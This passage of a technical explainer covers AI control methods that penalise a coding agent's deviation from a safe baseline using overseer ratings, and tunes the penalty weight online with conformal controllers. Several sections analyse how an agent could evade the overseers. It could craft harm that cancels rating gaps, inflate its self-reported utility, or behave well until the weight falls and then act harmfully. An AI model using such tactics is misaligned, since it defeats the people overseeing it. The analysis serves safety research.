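It passed only because it looked several steps ahead. In a single-step comparison, an agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch at the next step, so it loses only one step of activity by waiting. With a single auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the discount used in the experiments, disabling the switch has an unscaled penalty of 1. Comparing disabling the switch with actual shutdown gives a penalty of 250. Turner and colleagues fixed the single-step problem by simulating what happens if the agent takes the action and then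 does nothing for several steps. A version without a simulator disabled the switch unless its weight was above 1, and at those weights it would not have finished its task either.

### From attainable goals to arbitrary ratings

Calculating Q-values requires solving a separate planning problem for each auxiliary goal, which is feasible on a small grid but not for an agent that manages someone's email. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps the sum of absolute gaps but replaces the Q-values with overseers' scores, which can be any real numbers. An overseer can be a hand-written check for dangerous code or an estimate of uncertainty. The overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do.

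This freedom lets the designer measure harm more directly. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases, whether the waste is harmless oxygen or poison. Suppose one reaction has a utility score of 6 and releases 10 kg of oxygen, another has a score of 5 and releases 1 kg of poison, and shutting the plant down scores 0. The system chooses the oxygen reaction at weights below 1/9, the poisonous one from there up to 5, and shutdown from 5 upwards, so raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 makes the plant more dangerous. If an overseer rated the waste by toxicity instead, the poisonous reaction would be ruled out at a lower weight than the oxygen one.

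The generalisation requires the designer to find overseers that can recognise harm. Random auxiliary goals worked because Q-values reflect what the agent can still do in its world, but random ratings of patches would reflect nothing. A rating also covers only the consequences that the overseer foresees, whereas Q-values take account of everything that could follow an action.

Overman and Bayati also drop the scaling term, because they adjust the weight from experience anyway. Without scaling, an overseer that rates from 0 to 10 counts ten times as much as one that rates from 0 to 1, and no weight has a fixed meaning the way the threshold at 1 does.

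The absolute value is harder to justify for ratings. A higher Q-value can mean that the agent has gained power, but a higher safety rating should mean that the action is safer. In the earlier example, the four overseers rated the coding agent's baseline patch 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. If they all rated another patch 1.0, its penalty would be 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. A patch rated 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 would have the same penalty, even though every overseer trusts it less than the baseline. Lindner and colleagues raise a similar objection to measures that treat all change alike. If an agent found a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing its job, such a measure would give the agent a reason not to use it.

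A designer could count only the gaps where an action scores below the baseline. Actions that every overseer prefers to the baseline would then have no penalty, so if they also had higher utility scores, no finite weight would make the agent take the baseline everywhere. The agent could also escape the penalty entirely by tricking the overseers into rating a harmful patch highly. Using absolute gaps would at least penalise the agent for suspiciously good ratings.

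### The weight that excludes only harmful actions

If a designer's only aim is to exclude harmful actions, the weight needed depends on two numbers. The first, B, is the largest utility gain over the baseline that any candidate has in any state, or zero if none has a gain. The second, the overseer margin κ, is the smallest deviation penalty of any harmful candidate, meaning one with a loss above zero.

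After the penalty, a harmful candidate leads the baseline by its gain minus λ times its deviation penalty, which is at most B − λκ. When

λ ≥ B/κ

this is zero or less, so the candidate can at best tie with the baseline, and ties go to the baseline. The agent therefore chooses either the baseline, which is harmless by assumption, or another harmless candidate.

If only the bold patch in the worked example is harmful, B is 0.7, κ is 2.0, and a weight of 0.7/2.0 = 0.35 is enough. At that weight, the agent takes the mild patch, which scores 0.425 against the baseline's 0.3. The baseline wins outright only once the weight reaches 0.6.

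The difference can be much larger. In the earlier example of a rare state, an edit to a configuration file had a gain of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1, which raised the baseline threshold to 5. That threshold has to be high enough for the weighted penalty to outweigh the gain of every candidate, so the candidate with the smallest penalty usually sets it, whether or not it does any harm. If the edit is harmless, κ is still 2.0 and a weight of 0.35 still prevents all harm. If it is harmful, κ drops to 0.1 and the formula gives a weight of 7.

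That 7 is higher than necessary, since a weight of 5 already makes the agent take the baseline everywhere. B/κ can exceed the weight needed because it divides the largest gain by the smallest penalty, even when they belong to different actions. The smallest weight that makes every harmful candidate lose to the baseline is the largest ratio of gain to penalty among those candidates, which is 5 here. However, a designer can estimate B/κ from two bounds without listing every action. It also works for infinitely many states, provided that B is finite, κ is above zero and each state has a finite list of candidates.

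A weight above B/κ prevents harm, but the agent is useful only if the weight is also low enough for some harmless candidate to beat the baseline. If the bold patch is the harmful one, weights from 0.35 up to just below 0.6 meet both conditions. If the mild patch is harmful and the bold one is sound, no weight passes the B/κ test and still lets the agent choose the bold patch.

Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues object that, with a fixed step size, the designer might jump straight from a weight at which the agent does nothing to one at which it is unsafe. In the worked example, if the designer tries 1.1, then 0.6, then 0.1, the agent takes the baseline twice and then the unsafe bold patch. Smaller steps would find the range between 0.35 and 0.6, but a designer who doesn't know how wide the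 range is can't tell how small the steps must be.

### When harm comes in degrees

The margin κ treats a one-second delay and a stolen database alike, because both have a loss above zero. If the overseers barely notice tiny harms, κ is tiny too and B/κ is enormous. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* therefore includes a version for graded losses. It assumes that the penalty keeps pace with the loss, so that for some constant c > 0,

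Δ(s,a) ≥ cℓ(s,a)

for every candidate in every state. An action with a loss of at least ε then has a penalty of at least cε, and the same argument as before shows that a weight of

λ ≥ B/(cε)

excludes every such action. With B = 0.7 and c = 2, a weight of 0.35 excludes actions with a loss of 1, a weight of 0.7 excludes losses of 0.5 or more, and a weight of 7 excludes losses of 0.05 or more.

Halving the loss the user will tolerate doubles the weight needed. If losses can be arbitrarily small, the formula gives no finite weight that removes them all. If every loss is either 0 or 1, setting ε = 1 shows that a weight of B/c removes all harm. The assumption is still a strong one to make about the overseers. Small harms can have small penalties, but if any harmful action has a penalty of zero, however slight the harm, the assumption is false for every c.

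### What errors in the ratings do

Suppose that overseer i's rating can differ from an ideal rating by at most σi, and let σ be the sum of these limits over all the overseers. The penalty can then be wrong by up to 2σ, because each gap compares two ratings and both can be wrong. If the harmful actions have a margin of κ* under the ideal ratings, their margin under the real ones is at least κ* − 2σ. As long as this is positive, a sufficient weight is

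λ ≥ B/(κ* − 2σ)

If the ratings in the worked example are the ideal ones and only the bold patch is harmful, κ* is 2.0 and B is 0.7. With four overseers, the weight grows as follows.

| Largest error in each rating | Total σ | Margin κ* − 2σ | Sufficient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.75 |
| 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 8.75 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0 | none |

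The formula stops working when σ reaches half the ideal margin. In this state, some of the margin would survive errors of 0.25. The first overseer's gap is 0.6, and errors of that size in two ratings can shrink it by at most 0.5. That leaves a penalty of 0.1, so a weight of 7 is still enough. Errors of 0.3 could remove all four gaps, and the agent would then choose the bold patch over the baseline at any weight.

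The useful range disappears much sooner. With errors of up to 0.1 in each rating, the penalty for the sound mild patch could rise from 0.5 to 1.3, and the baseline would then beat it at weights above about 0.23. The weight of 0.58 that guards against the worst error in the bold patch's ratings could therefore make the agent reject the mild patch too.

### Random noise

Language models often rate the same text differently from run to run. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models score answers to 29 questions, with 50 trials each, and found that 44.7% of the variance in the scores came from differences between runs. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Overman and Bayati use as an overseer, seems steadier. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), its reliability across repeated runs was 0.935 on one benchmark and 0.906 on another, where 1 means perfect agreement.

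The deviation penalty takes the absolute value of each overseer's gap before adding them up, so random errors in opposite directions don't cancel as they would in an average. Suppose ten overseers rate a patch that is exactly as good as the baseline, and each rating has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, or half a point on a ten-point scale. The expected gap for each overseer is 2 × 0.05/√π, or about 0.056, so the patch has an expected penalty of about 0.56 even though it is no better or worse than the baseline. If the designer averaged the ratings first and multiplied the resulting gap by ten, the expected penalty would be about 0.18. But averaging would also cancel real disagreement, such as when one overseer marks the patch down for a security hole and another marks it up for tidy code.

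This kind of noise mostly makes the agent less useful, because it penalises harmless actions close to the baseline while leaving the expected penalty for a harmful action with large gaps roughly unchanged. The noise can also give an undetected harmful action a positive penalty. That is enough for a finite threshold in theory, but the penalty contains no information about the harm.

### Errors that overseers share

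Repeated ratings don't correct an overseer that is consistently wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested language models as essay markers and found that each had its own bias, so "replication sharpens a biased estimate". If an overseer rates everything 0.2 too high, the error disappears when the formula subtracts the baseline's rating from the action's. But if it misses one kind of security hole, the error remains, because it affects the rating of the harmful patch and not the baseline's.

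Even with a failure like that, a finite weight can still stop the bold patch if one overseer notices the hole. If the first three overseers in the worked example rated the patch exactly like the baseline, the fourth would still contribute a gap of 0.4, and a weight of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 would stop it. A majority vote would have approved it. At that weight the agent also rejects the mild patch, which loses to the baseline at any weight from 0.6 upward. If all four overseers miss the hole, no weight is enough.

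How often all the overseers miss the same security hole depends on whether they fail independently. If four overseers each miss 10% of holes, all four miss one hole in 10,000 when their failures are independent, and one in ten when they have identical blind spots.

Language models appear to share many of their mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on how pairs of sentences relate logically, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items from the main dataset, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The rate may not carry over to code, because whether a security hole exists is more clear-cut than the correct answer on an ambiguous sentence.

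A standard formula converts such clustering into an equivalent number of independent judges. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, that number is

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For Kohli's nine models, ρ was 0.391, which gives 2.18. The first five models accounted for 1.96 of this, and adding any number of models with the same correlation would not raise it above about 2.6.

Using better models doesn't solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. Combining six leading models with five small open-weight ones helped more, raising the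 equivalent number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83.

In that experiment, a majority vote of the three leading models was still slightly more accurate than a majority vote of the mixed group, at 93.3% against 91.5%. But the mixed group may be the better choice for the deviation penalty, because one overseer that detects the harm is enough to keep the margin above zero. The equivalent number describes the variance of an average and doesn't predict how often every overseer will miss the same harm. A designer would have to measure that rate directly by testing the overseers on known harmful actions.

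Running one model ten times gives the least diverse set of overseers. If all ten give identical ratings, every penalty is ten times as large as with one overseer, so a tenth of the weight produces exactly the same choices. The effect of adding overseers in practice has to be tested by experiment. Overman and Bayati give each run a different random sample of files from the code base, which helps if the harm can be recognised only by seeing a particular file, but not if the model never recognises that type of attack.

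### Harm that resembles the default

An agent that wants to get a harmful patch past the overseers can also look for one with a small penalty. The patch's ratings only need to be close to the baseline's. If a security hole lowers the patch's rating from every overseer by 0.2 and tidying elsewhere in the code raises each rating by 0.2, the changes cancel and the penalty is zero.

Separate ratings for separate qualities make this harder. If one overseer rates only security and another only style, tidy code can't close the gap in the security rating caused by a security hole. But the agent can still search for harm that the security overseer can't see. The more candidates it can try before presenting its list, the more likely it is to find some, so a margin measured on ordinary mistakes may be far too optimistic for an agent deliberately evading the overseers.

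### An agent that scores its own utility

B depends on the utility scores, which may come from the agent itself. In Overman and Bayati's tests with text games, the agent rated the usefulness of its own options from 0 to 10. An agent that is set on a harmful action, or merely overconfident about it, can give it a high score.

If utility scores have no upper limit, exaggerating one can raise the required weight without limit. Suppose the coding agent raises the bold patch's utility score from 1.0 to 100. The gain over the baseline becomes 99.7, and the weight needed to exclude the patch rises from 0.35 to 49.85. If the agent had inflated every score by the same known factor, the designer could compensate by multiplying the weight by that factor, as Turner and colleagues proved for their penalty. Raising the weight doesn't work well when the agent exaggerates the score of a single action, because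 a weight of 49.85 also rules out the mild patch.

Limiting the scores to a range from 0 to 1 caps B at 1, so a weight of 1/κ excludes every harmful action whatever scores the agent reports. With a margin of 2.0, the weight is 0.5 instead of 0.35, and an honest agent would still choose the mild patch. A dishonest agent could make itself less useful by giving the mild patch a score of 0, but it couldn't get the bold patch chosen. The designer has to enforce the limit by clipping the scores. Stretching them to fill the range in each state would also cap B, but it would turn a trivial advantage of 0.01 into a gain of 1 whenever no action on the list was better.

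A safer option is to base the utility score on something the agent doesn't control. In the coding experiments, Overman and Bayati used the number of steps they allowed the agent for each patch. The agent can't inflate this number, but it measures effort instead of quality, so the agent may choose a worse long patch over a good short one.

With capped scores, a designer knows that B is at most 1. The margin κ is much harder to find, because it is the smallest penalty among the harmful actions, and a designer who could identify all of those in advance wouldn't need the overseers. Testing known attacks gives only an upper bound on κ, but guaranteeing that the weight is high enough requires a lower bound. The ratio B/κ therefore explains why good overseers allow a low weight, but a designer can rarely use it to set the weight before the agent starts work.

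## Adjusting the penalty weight from observed losses

If a designer can't calculate a sufficient penalty weight and picks a very large one in the hope that it is enough, the agent will probably do very little. Lekeufack and colleagues gave their simulated robot a fixed, very large reward for keeping away from pedestrians, and it never reached the far side of the scene. With no such reward, it crossed in 8.6 seconds but hit someone.

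The right weight can also change while the agent works, because it depends on the states the agent encounters and on how well the overseers recognise the harm in them. Lekeufack and colleagues therefore adjust the caution setting after every step, using the losses the agent has caused so far. They call this conformal decision theory, after conformal prediction, a statistical technique that makes forecasts wide enough to contain the true outcome at a chosen rate. At three of the four settings they tried, the robot using this method crossed in 16 to 18 seconds without a collision.

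### The update rule

The user chooses a target rate α, which is the long-run average loss they are willing to accept. They also choose a starting weight λ0 and a step size η, which determines how strongly the weight reacts. After each step, a small program called the controller observes the loss ℓ of the action that the agent took, and sets

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, an action with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.095, and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel the increase from one harmful action, and the weight stays level on average when one action in 20 is harmful.

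The controller doesn't need to know the baseline threshold λ̄, the utility scores, the ratings, or what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

### Eventual safety

Raising the weight after harm helps only if a high enough weight stops the harm. Lekeufack and colleagues call a family of decision rules eventually safe if there are a weight λsafe, a number of steps K and a loss level αsafe such that, whatever states the agent meets, keeping the weight at or above λsafe for K steps in a row keeps the average loss over those steps at or below αsafe. The K steps allow for agents that can't become safe at once, such as a moving robot that needs time to change its path.

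The baseline threshold lemma shows that the penalised rule is eventually safe, with λsafe = λ̄, K = 1 and αsafe = 0. The agent takes the baseline at any weight of at least λ̄, and the baseline has zero loss by assumption. From here on, the guarantee depends on the baseline being harmless.

The weight B/κ, which excludes only harmful actions, can also serve as λsafe. In the example with the harmless configuration edit, B/κ is 0.35 and λ̄ is 5. The bound below holds with either value and is tighter with the smaller one.

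### The bound and its proof

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applies the controller to the penalised rule. If λ0 is at most λ̄ + η, the average loss over the first n steps is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ0)/η + 1)/n

To prove this, start by adding up the updates. Each step changes the weight by η times the difference between the loss and α, so after n steps the weight is

λn = λ0 + η(total loss − αn)

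Dividing by ηn and rearranging gives

average loss = α + (λn − λ0)/(ηn)

The average can therefore stay well above α only if the weight keeps rising.

But the weight never exceeds λ̄ + η. If it is at λ̄ or higher, the agent takes the baseline, so the loss is zero and the weight doesn't rise. If it is below λ̄, one step can raise it by at most η. Substituting λ̄ + η for λn gives the bound.

The proof uses no probabilities, so the bound holds even if an adversary picks the states. It also holds when the agent's predictions are poor. In a stock-trading simulation, Lekeufack and colleagues gave the agent forecasts that were slightly worse than having none, and the controller still kept its losses at the chosen limit, though it couldn't make the trades profitable.

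With α = 0.05, η = 0.1 and λ0 = 0, the bound on the average loss is as follows.

| Baseline threshold λ̄ | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.057 | 0.0507 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.101 | 0.0551 |

The bound on total loss is αn plus a fixed amount, (λ̄ − λ0)/η + 1. This fixed amount is 7 when the threshold λ̄ is 0.6 and 51 when it is 5. With the higher threshold, the bound permits 56 harmful actions in the first 100 steps, which is a very weak guarantee.

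A user can run the controller without knowing λ̄, but needs λ̄ or an upper limit on it to calculate these figures. Without either, the user knows what average loss to expect in the long run but not how long it will take to reach it.

### A state that uses up the bound

In Overman and Bayati's one-state example, the agent incurs nearly all of the fixed amount, so the amount isn't just a weakness of the proof. The threshold in this example equals the risky action's utility gain G. If that action has a loss of 1, the agent does harm at every step until the weight reaches G.

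With G = 5 and the same settings as before, the weight rises by 0.095 per step, so the agent takes the harmful action 53 times in a row. The bound on total loss after 53 steps is 53.65.

By the time the weight reaches the threshold in this example, the total loss exceeds α times the number of steps by at least G/η. The bound allows an excess of G/η + 1, so it cannot be lowered by more than one unit of loss and still hold in every case. A designer who wants less early harm has to change the controller's settings. For example, starting the weight at 4 instead of 0 would reduce the fixed amount from 51 to 11.

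### How the allowance gets spent

The agent doesn't stay with the baseline after the weight reaches the threshold, because every harmless step lowers the weight by ηα. In the one-state example, the weight soon drops below 5 and the agent does harm again. From then on, it takes the harmful action once every 20 steps. The average loss settles at exactly 5%, as the user asked, even though the action does harm every time the agent takes it. The controller stores only one number, so it has no record of which action caused the harm.

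The adjustment therefore moves the agent towards the target rate of harm, rather than just keeping it below that rate. If the agent does less harm than the target allows, the penalty weight falls until the agent does more harm or until lowering the weight further would not make any harmful action attractive.

A limit on average loss also allows all the harm to occur in one stretch. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a forecasting rule that ignores the data. If the target error rate is α, the rule gives the widest possible range for the first 1 − α of the steps, which is never wrong, and the narrowest for the rest, which can be wrong every time. Its average error rate still meets the target. Similarly, a coding agent with a 5% target could meet it by producing 950 harmless patches followed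 by 50 with security holes.

An agent that understood the controller could deliberately behave well for a long time to bring the weight down, then choose a harmful action that a higher weight would have excluded.

### A floor at zero

The update rule allows the weight to become negative. Starting from zero, 1,000 harmless steps lower it by 5. The agent can then take about 53 consecutive harmful actions before the weight returns to zero, and a total of 59 before it reaches a threshold of 0.6.

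A negative weight also turns the penalty into a reward. At λ = −1, the bold patch in the worked example scores 1.0 + 2.0 = 3.0. A patch with a utility score of 0.1 and a deviation penalty of 3.2 would score 3.3, and the agent would choose it because the overseers had rated it so differently from the baseline.

Control engineers call a similar problem integrator windup. *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) describes controllers that keep adding up errors even after the machine they control has reached its physical limit. The penalty weight similarly keeps falling even though an agent at weight zero already ignores the overseers completely.

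The simplest fix is a floor:

new λ = max{0, λ + η(ℓ − α)}

Overman and Bayati used this version in their coding experiment, although their theorem is about the version without a floor. The proof needs only a small change. The floor can raise the weight but never lower it, so adding up the updates now gives

λn ≥ λ0 + η(total loss − αn)

and therefore

average loss ≤ α + (λn − λ0)/(ηn)

The weight still can't exceed λ̄ + η, because the floor only sets it to zero and λ̄ is never negative. So the bound doesn't change.

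A floor of zero on the weight also bounds the total loss over every stretch of the run. Any stretch of W steps begins with a weight of at least zero, so its total loss is at most αW + λ̄/η + 1. If λ̄ is 0.6, no 100 consecutive steps can contain more than 12 harmful actions, however well the agent behaved beforehand. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound of the same form for forecasting errors, using a control variable with both an upper and a lower limit.

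The floor doesn't eliminate the harm done while learning about a new danger. After a long harmless period the weight is zero, and if the agent then enters a state with a threshold of 5, it can take 53 harmful actions in a row.

### Choosing the step size

A larger step size reduces the early harm. Raising η from 0.1 to 1 lowers the fixed amount from 51 to 6 when λ̄ is 5. Lekeufack and colleagues' robot collided only at the smallest of their four step sizes, and they attribute such collisions to the planner adapting too slowly.

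The drawback is that the agent overreacts to single events. At η = 1, one harmful action raises the weight by 0.95. In the worked example, an agent that had been working at weight zero would then fall back on the baseline for the next eight steps, even if the task had not changed.

Some of this instability is unavoidable. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) studies the same kind of controller in forecasting. Over 10,000 steps, even a forecaster with an error probability of exactly 5% at each step typically makes about 22 more or fewer errors than the expected 500. A controller with a constant step size keeps this difference within a fixed limit however long it runs, so it must correct for chance variation as if something had changed.

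They prove that this reduces accuracy when conditions are stable. An algorithm avoids the loss, up to a constant factor, if its average error rate is allowed to differ from the target by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n. A constant step size forces the difference to shrink like 1/n, which is much stricter.

Step sizes that shrink over time reduce the oscillation but loosen the guarantee. Suppose the step size is 0.1/√t at step t, the weight has a floor at zero and λ̄ is 0.6. After 10,000 steps, the average loss can exceed the target by up to 0.07, compared with 0.0007 for a constant step size. The controller also reacts more slowly to dangers that appear late. Since an agent's tasks are likely to change, a constant step size seems safer, despite the oscillation.

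### A target of zero

If α = 0, the weight rises after every loss and never falls. The bound on total loss becomes

(λ̄ − λ0)/η + 1

which doesn't grow with the number of steps. With η = 0.1 and λ0 = 0, the agent can cause a total loss of at most 7 if λ̄ is 0.6 and at most 51 if λ̄ is 5, even if it runs for ever. In the one-state example it would take the harmful action 50 times and then never again.

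This method comes closest to what people usually mean by falling back on a safe default, but one dangerous state can permanently make the agent less useful everywhere else. If a rare state pushes the weight up to 5, the weight stays there even if the agent never meets that state again. A false report of harm also raises the weight permanently. If false reports keep coming, the weight rises without limit, and the agent eventually takes the baseline in every state.

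### Wrong and late reports of harm

The proof assumes that the controller receives the exact loss immediately. In practice, a reviewer, a set of tests or another model has to estimate the loss, often much later.

Errors that average zero at each step do little lasting damage. Overman and Bayati prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, they add no more than

σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

to the bound, where σ limits how widely the errors spread. With σ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.049 after 100 steps and 0.015 after 1,000.

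A judge that only answers "harmful" or "harmless" can't make errors of this kind. If the action is harmless, the only possible error is a false alarm, and if the action is harmful, the only possible error is a miss. Suppose the judge misses a share m of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on a share f of harmless ones. If the true rate of harm is r, the reported rate is r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f. The controller holds the reported rate to α in the long run, so the true rate can be as high as

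(α − f)/(1 − m − f)

If the target is 5% and the judge misses 30% of harmful actions but raises no false alarms, the true rate of harmful actions can reach 7.1%. If the judge also flags 2% of harmless actions, the true rate can reach only 4.4%. If it flags more than 5% of harmless actions, the reported rate is above the target even when the agent always takes the baseline, so the weight rises without limit.

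The formula assumes that the judge misses harmful actions at random. If the judge never detects one type of attack, the weight falls after every attack of that type, and the controller does nothing to limit them. This is likely to happen with deliberately hidden harm.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) analyses the corresponding problem in forecasting, where false alarms and misses cancel out if they are equally numerous. Flipping reports at random doesn't make them equally numerous. In the paper's image-recognition test, random flips made the system too cautious, presumably because the system was usually right, so most flips produced false alarms.

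As a partial remedy, they also propose that the controller should ignore any report of an error when the system's forecast is so wide that it can't be wrong. A designer who trusts the baseline could similarly ignore reports of harm whenever the agent takes the baseline action, which would stop false alarms from raising the weight indefinitely. But if the baseline does cause harm, this would discard the evidence of that harm.

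Delay is simpler to account for. If every loss becomes known within D steps, Overman and Bayati show that the bound becomes

α + ((λ̄ − λ0)/η + D + 1)/n

because the agent can continue doing harm for up to D steps before the weight reacts. Suppose a coding agent submits 100 patches a day and it takes up to 30 days to discover a security hole. D is then 3,000, which adds 0.3 to the bound after 10,000 patches.

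This result requires every loss to be observed eventually. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that a system may lack the resources to track every pending outcome and so lose some of the reports. Late reports may also be out of date, a problem that *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) examines in forecasting. If the agent has moved to a new code base in the meantime, last month's security holes may be of little use in setting its current weight.

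### When the baseline does some harm

The original theorem of Lekeufack and colleagues doesn't require a perfectly harmless baseline. It requires only that αsafe is no higher than α, and its bound on the average loss after n steps is

α + ((λsafe − λ0)/η + K)/n

for n of at least K. The proof is similar, except that the weight can now rise by up to Kη above λsafe before a run of K safe steps brings it back. For example, if the baseline never causes more than one loss of 1 in any 20 consecutive steps, the guarantee holds for a target of 5% with K = 20.

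The definition is strict because it applies to every run of K steps. A baseline that fails at random 1% of the time doesn't satisfy it for any K with a 5% target, because failures will eventually cluster closely enough to push some run of K steps above 5%. The weight still falls on average whenever the agent is taking this baseline, so the long-run average loss is at most 5% with probability one, but no fixed bound holds for every possible sequence.

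The guarantee fails if the baseline's average loss is above the target. Suppose the baseline causes harm 8% of the time and the target is 5%. Once the weight is above λ̄, the agent always chooses the baseline, and the weight rises by an average of 0.003 per step at η = 0.1. The weight keeps rising without limit, and the average loss approaches 8%.

The other candidates may even be safer than the baseline. If they cause harm only 2% of the time, the agent can meet the target as long as the weight stays low. But an unlucky series of losses may push the weight above λ̄, and the agent then takes the more harmful baseline, which pushes the weight up further. A designer can watch for a weight that keeps rising while the agent takes only the baseline. This means either the baseline is causing harm or the reports are wrong.

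Experiments by Huang and colleagues show why a cautious default may not be harmless. A simulated car on a motorway switched from a fast driving policy to a cautious one when it was uncertain about the distance to other cars. The car couldn't drive slower than 20 metres per second, so it couldn't stop. Each run ended at a collision or after 40 seconds. When the researchers raised the top speed from 30 to 40 metres per second, beyond the speeds used in training, the switching car lasted 37.8 seconds on average, compared with 19.4 for a car using only the fast policy. The guarantee limited the rate of errors in predicting distances, so the car could still crash without exceeding the permitted rate.

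### Rare catastrophes

A system can meet its target on average even when the worst outcome has happened. At the smallest step size, Lekeufack and colleagues' robot stayed an average of 3.3 metres from the nearest pedestrian, well above its 2-metre target, but still collided with someone.

Lowering the target rate doesn't solve this. Suppose a user will accept one catastrophe in a million steps and sets α = 0.000001. With λ̄ = 0.6, η = 0.1 and λ0 = 0, the bound still permits seven catastrophes before the weight is high enough. Their contribution to the average falls to one in a million only after seven million steps. The controller raises the weight only after harm has happened, which doesn't help if the first catastrophe can't be undone. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions separately.

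Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, argue that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. They aim to limit the total chance of catastrophe rather than the average chance per step. An agent with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe at each step has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe.

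Their agent can ask a mentor what to do, and it never needs to see a loss. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern and advice for one situation also works in similar ones, the share of steps on which the agent asks can fall to zero as runs get longer, and so can the gap between its total chance of catastrophe and the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic idea as asking for help unless the current state is close to one the agent has asked about before.

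Asking in this way is also a fallback, but unfamiliarity triggers it before any harm occurs. The guarantee requires a competent mentor and a reliable way to recognise similar situations, neither of which the controller needs.

### Calibrating before deployment

A designer with records of past cases can also set the level of caution before the system starts work. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (Joshi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows an existing policy people want to keep (the "baseline") and switches to a safer action (the "fallback") only in risky cases. A score estimates how much switching would reduce the risk in each case, and the system switches whenever the score reaches a cut-off.

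They choose the cut-off using n past cases with known outcomes. For each possible cut-off, they count how many of these cases would have ended in a violation, meaning a loss above an agreed level. They then take the highest cut-off, which switches least often, for which

(violations + 1)/(n + 1)

is within the risk budget. With 999 past cases and a budget of 5%, the system may have at most 49 violations.

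If the safer action can never cause a violation, the expected risk in the next case is within the budget. The proof assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, which means roughly that they all come from the same mix of cases and their order doesn't matter. Without such an action, switching can create violations as well as prevent them. The risk may then exceed the budget by an amount proportional to (log n)/n, and that result requires further assumptions.

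In one test, the system read chest X-rays and chose between no action, antibiotics, quarantine and additional testing. Losses ran from 0 to 10, and the worst possible loss for additional testing was 6, so it was exactly safe when a violation meant a loss of 7 or more. If a violation meant a loss of 6 or more, none of the four actions would have been exactly safe. The existing policy had a violation rate of 4%. With a limit of 2%, the system switched to additional testing for 6% of patients and met the limit. The average loss rose from 0.53 to 0.63, whereas choosing additional testing for everyone would have raised it to 3.42.

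In another test, a system passed difficult questions from a small language model to a larger one. With an allowed error rate of 30%, it sent 48% of the questions to the larger model, compared with 63% when it chose them at random, and used 19% less computing power. The larger model was itself wrong 23.4% of the time, so no system could have guaranteed an error rate of, say, 5% by using it as a fallback.

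The main advantage of calibrating in advance is that the system doesn't have to cause harm while it learns how cautious to be. However, the guarantee no longer applies if the cases change after calibration, and an agent's own actions can change them. It also doesn't apply if an agent deliberately behaves well during calibration and badly afterwards. The online controller's bound holds in both situations if the controller observes the losses.

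The method also doesn't transfer directly to the penalised rule, even with a perfectly harmless baseline. Joshi and colleagues' proof relies on switching more often to an exactly safe action never increasing the number of violations. Raising the penalty weight can increase violations, because the agent may move to another risky candidate before it reaches the baseline, as in the worked example when only the mild patch has a security hole. Lekeufack and colleagues' own version for calibration in advance has the same restriction, since it assumes that more caution never increases the loss. The online controller avoids the problem because its proof depends only on what happens at high weights.

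## Experiments with coding agents, text games and a gridworld

The bound on average loss holds even with poor overseers, as long as every harmful action receives some penalty. The bound doesn't cover how much useful work the agent still does at a given rate of harm, so an experiment has to measure that. Overman and Bayati tested their method on a coding agent, two text games and a small grid world.

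### The coding test

The coding test used SWE-bench Lite, which contains 300 real issues from popular Python projects such as Django and matplotlib. Each issue is a bug report or feature request with tests that a correct patch must pass. For every issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a high-effort patch in 9 to 12 steps, a medium-effort one in 5 to 8 and a low-effort one in 1 to 4. A step could be reading a file or running the tests, for example. The utility score was the number of steps allowed divided by 12, and the low-effort patch was the baseline.

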